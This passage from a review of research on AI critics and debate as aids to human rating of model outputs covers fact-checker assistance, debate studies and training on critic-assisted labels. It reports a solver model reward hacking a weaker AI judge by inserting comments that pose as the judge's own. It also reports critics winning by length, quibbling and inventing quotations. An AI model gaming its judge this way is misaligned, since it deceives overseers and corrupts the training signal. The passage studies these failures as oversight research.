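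*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later reported a consistent result. On programming and logic problems, exchanges between a critic and the model that proposed the answer improved a judge's labels only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals made no difference. This suggests that a critic's ability to recognise wrong answers matters more than its skill in arguing, and preference training may improve only its arguing.

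The experiments by Wen and colleagues also suggest that critiques can add less than they seem to. In school mathematics, their participants scored 44% working alone, 69% after reading a 72-billion-parameter model's answers, and 70% after also reading its critiques, a gain of one question out of 64. With a smaller model, the gain from critiques was two questions in mathematics and five in the English test. Most of the improvement over working alone came from seeing the answers.

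### When help misleads

A critique can also lead a rater to abandon a correct judgement. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues measured this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People recruited online and an AI fact-checker judged whether the same sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The most revealing results are for 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict and was right only 60.5% of the time. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

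Raters who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence did better than unassisted raters when the fact-checker was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts reached about 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, the fuller help did not significantly improve their performance.

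A critique usually contains both reasoning and a verdict, so critics could mislead raters in the same way. The result also suggests having the critic point to something the rater can check. For example, a critique of `n_lists` could include three lines of code that add an item to one list and print all three lists. However, the assistant did worse on these sentences than the people it was assisting. A critic that is right 90% of the time would mislead raters much less often, and its reasoning might do more good than harm.

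The benefit also depended on the raters' experience. In a later round, after raters from the same pool had practised, unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, seeing evidence no longer helped, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, made raters less accurate. A short trial with beginners may therefore overstate how much a critic would help contractors who review code every day.

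Jain and colleagues got their best result by using the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people with evidence for the rest. This gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% for the combined method when the people had no evidence. The equivalent for critiques would be to ask for human judgement only where the critic and its reward model have low confidence.

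Another possible remedy is to let a second model answer the critic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, describes showing critiques to raters as a natural way to improve their judgements. But it notes that raters may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate. It suggests adding critiques of critiques, which leads to debate, where two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge.

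Two studies have compared debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. Their experiments had 507 participants in total. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it near 50%.

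The second result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, and the debate group started ten points lower. The final scores differ by nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size. The first study is better evidence because it had 448 sessions of each kind. In both studies, the lone adviser had to defend an assigned position, so the results apply best to a critic that always argues that the answer is wrong. A critic whose training penalises false claims should mislead people less.

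### Using a critique's score as the verdict

Developers could also judge an answer without the rater. A critic writes several critiques of the answer, the helpfulness model scores them, and the highest score becomes the verdict. If even the best critique scores low, the answer is probably good. Saunders and colleagues call this a simple form of two-step debate, because the answer is the first step and the critique is the second.

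One test used pairs of summaries written by the same person, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The model wrote N critiques of each, and the summary whose best critique scored lower was counted as the honest one. For comparison, the model also estimated, without writing critiques, how likely each summary was to contain a flaw.

Drawing more critiques made the verdicts more accurate, but their accuracy never reached that of the direct estimates and appeared to level off. Saunders and colleagues concluded that, for summaries, training on people's judgements of critiques might be no better than training on their direct judgements of answers.

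One likely cause is that the helpfulness score doesn't measure severity. Suppose the honest summary has a misspelt word and the misleading one gets the ending wrong. If a critique of the spelling scores 0.90 and a critique of the ending scores 0.85, the method picks the misleading summary. Drawing more critiques can't fix this, because with enough attempts the critic will find some valid quibble about almost any summary. Saunders and colleagues expected better results from a model trained to score severity, or from a preference-based reward model that takes the critique as part of its input.

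The test may also have understated the value of critiques, because people can judge a summary fairly well without them. Labellers sometimes miss a flaw through carelessness, but such slips largely cancel out. Critiques should help more on tasks where people make the same mistake every time. If none of the reviewers know about a common security hole, a model trained on their verdicts will learn to accept code that contains it. A critic could still describe the hole, and reviewers could confirm it once they knew where to look.

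### What a model can tell and what it can explain

The direct estimates did better, which raises the possibility that a model can recognise a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. Raters would then reward flawed answers that the model itself could have rejected. To look for this, Saunders and colleagues measured three abilities on one scale:

- **Generating:** the quality of a single answer from the model.
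- **Discriminating:** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model chooses the one it thinks less likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing:** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model writes a critique of each and a person chooses the answer whose critique is less valid or less severe.

The gaps are the differences between these measures. One way to score each measure is by how often the chosen answer beats one picked at random from the two. A single answer scores 50%. Always choosing the better answer scores 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as a tie, worth half a win. If a model scored 62% for discriminating and 57% for critiquing, the five-point gap would suggest that it notices some flaws without explaining them convincingly.

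For summaries, models were better at spotting flaws than at critiquing them. Larger models were better at both, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Models were also better at spotting flaws on a logic puzzle, but they were better at critiquing on addition and reading comprehension. In these three artificial tasks, a program checked the critiques, so a model could guess at a flaw and get credit only if it was real. That check gives critiquing an advantage, as does the check by a person in the summary task.

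A positive gap doesn't prove that the model detects flaws that it leaves out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might rate a summary lower because it recognises the style of a labeller whose summaries often had flaws, without having found any flaw in that summary.

They also tried choosing from more than two answers by having people rate the critiques. Choosing from four worked better than choosing from two, but eight was possibly worse than four. The results were noisy, but if the drop is real, it looks like a small case of overoptimisation. The critic correctly points out minor flaws in some good answers, and some bad answers have flaws it can't detect, so a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that seems perfect.

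McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to extract what a model knows. They had trained classifiers to tell tampered code from the original, and they selected the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these cases, so a classifier's score is not an upper limit on what a critic can find. One possible reason is that writing a critique lets the model work through the code, while a classifier answers immediately. The researchers left the gap between classifiers and critics to future work.

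### Training a model on the labels

McAleese and colleagues never trained an answering model on labels from raters who were assisted by critiques. They say the ideal test would be to run RLHF twice, with and without critiques for the raters, and compare the code that the two models write. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

They also say the assumption might fail because critics can introduce consistent errors. Suppose unassisted raters choose the worse of two programs 20% of the time, at random. With enough comparisons, the reward model still learns to score the better program higher. Then suppose a critic halves the error rate, but all the remaining errors concern one safe library that the critic wrongly calls insecure. The labels are more accurate, yet the reward model learns to penalise the library and the answering model learns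 to avoid it. Adding raters wouldn't help if they all read critiques from the same critic.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a very small example of how a shared critique might bring raters' scores closer together. Four people who rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Ratings of a single conference paper can't establish an effect, but developers should be wary of treating higher agreement among assisted raters as proof of better labels.

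The closest test of the whole chain uses a model in place of the human rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version the judge read only the solution, and in the other it also read a critique. The critic earned a reward for every vote against the solution. The same model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

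Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

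This is evidence that critiques can improve the model trained on a judge's verdicts, but the critic had learned to persuade the judge, not to write critiques that people prefer. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. With a limit, it still learned to quibble about the wording of problems, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the judge was weaker, it invented quotations. In preliminary runs, using a critic that stayed fixed during training was no better than using none. If that holds for human raters, developers would have to keep retraining a critic like CriticGPT as the answering model changes.

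Other work supports parts of the chain. Shao and colleagues trained a proof writer using a grader whose critiques had been checked, but no person used those critiques to judge the proofs. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, by Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), trained experts criticised a model's video captions, the model revised them, and the researchers trained captioning models on the results. These models did better when the critiques were more accurate, complete and constructive. Critique quality can therefore affect a finished model, at least when people write the critiques and the model learns from corrected answers as well as from preferences.

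In June 2024, when OpenAI was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its labelling, McAleese and colleagues noted that few long-term studies of such systems track both contractors' productivity and the quality of the final model. There still seems to be no published experiment comparing an answering model trained on labels from people who had a preference-trained critic with one trained on labels from people who had no critic.
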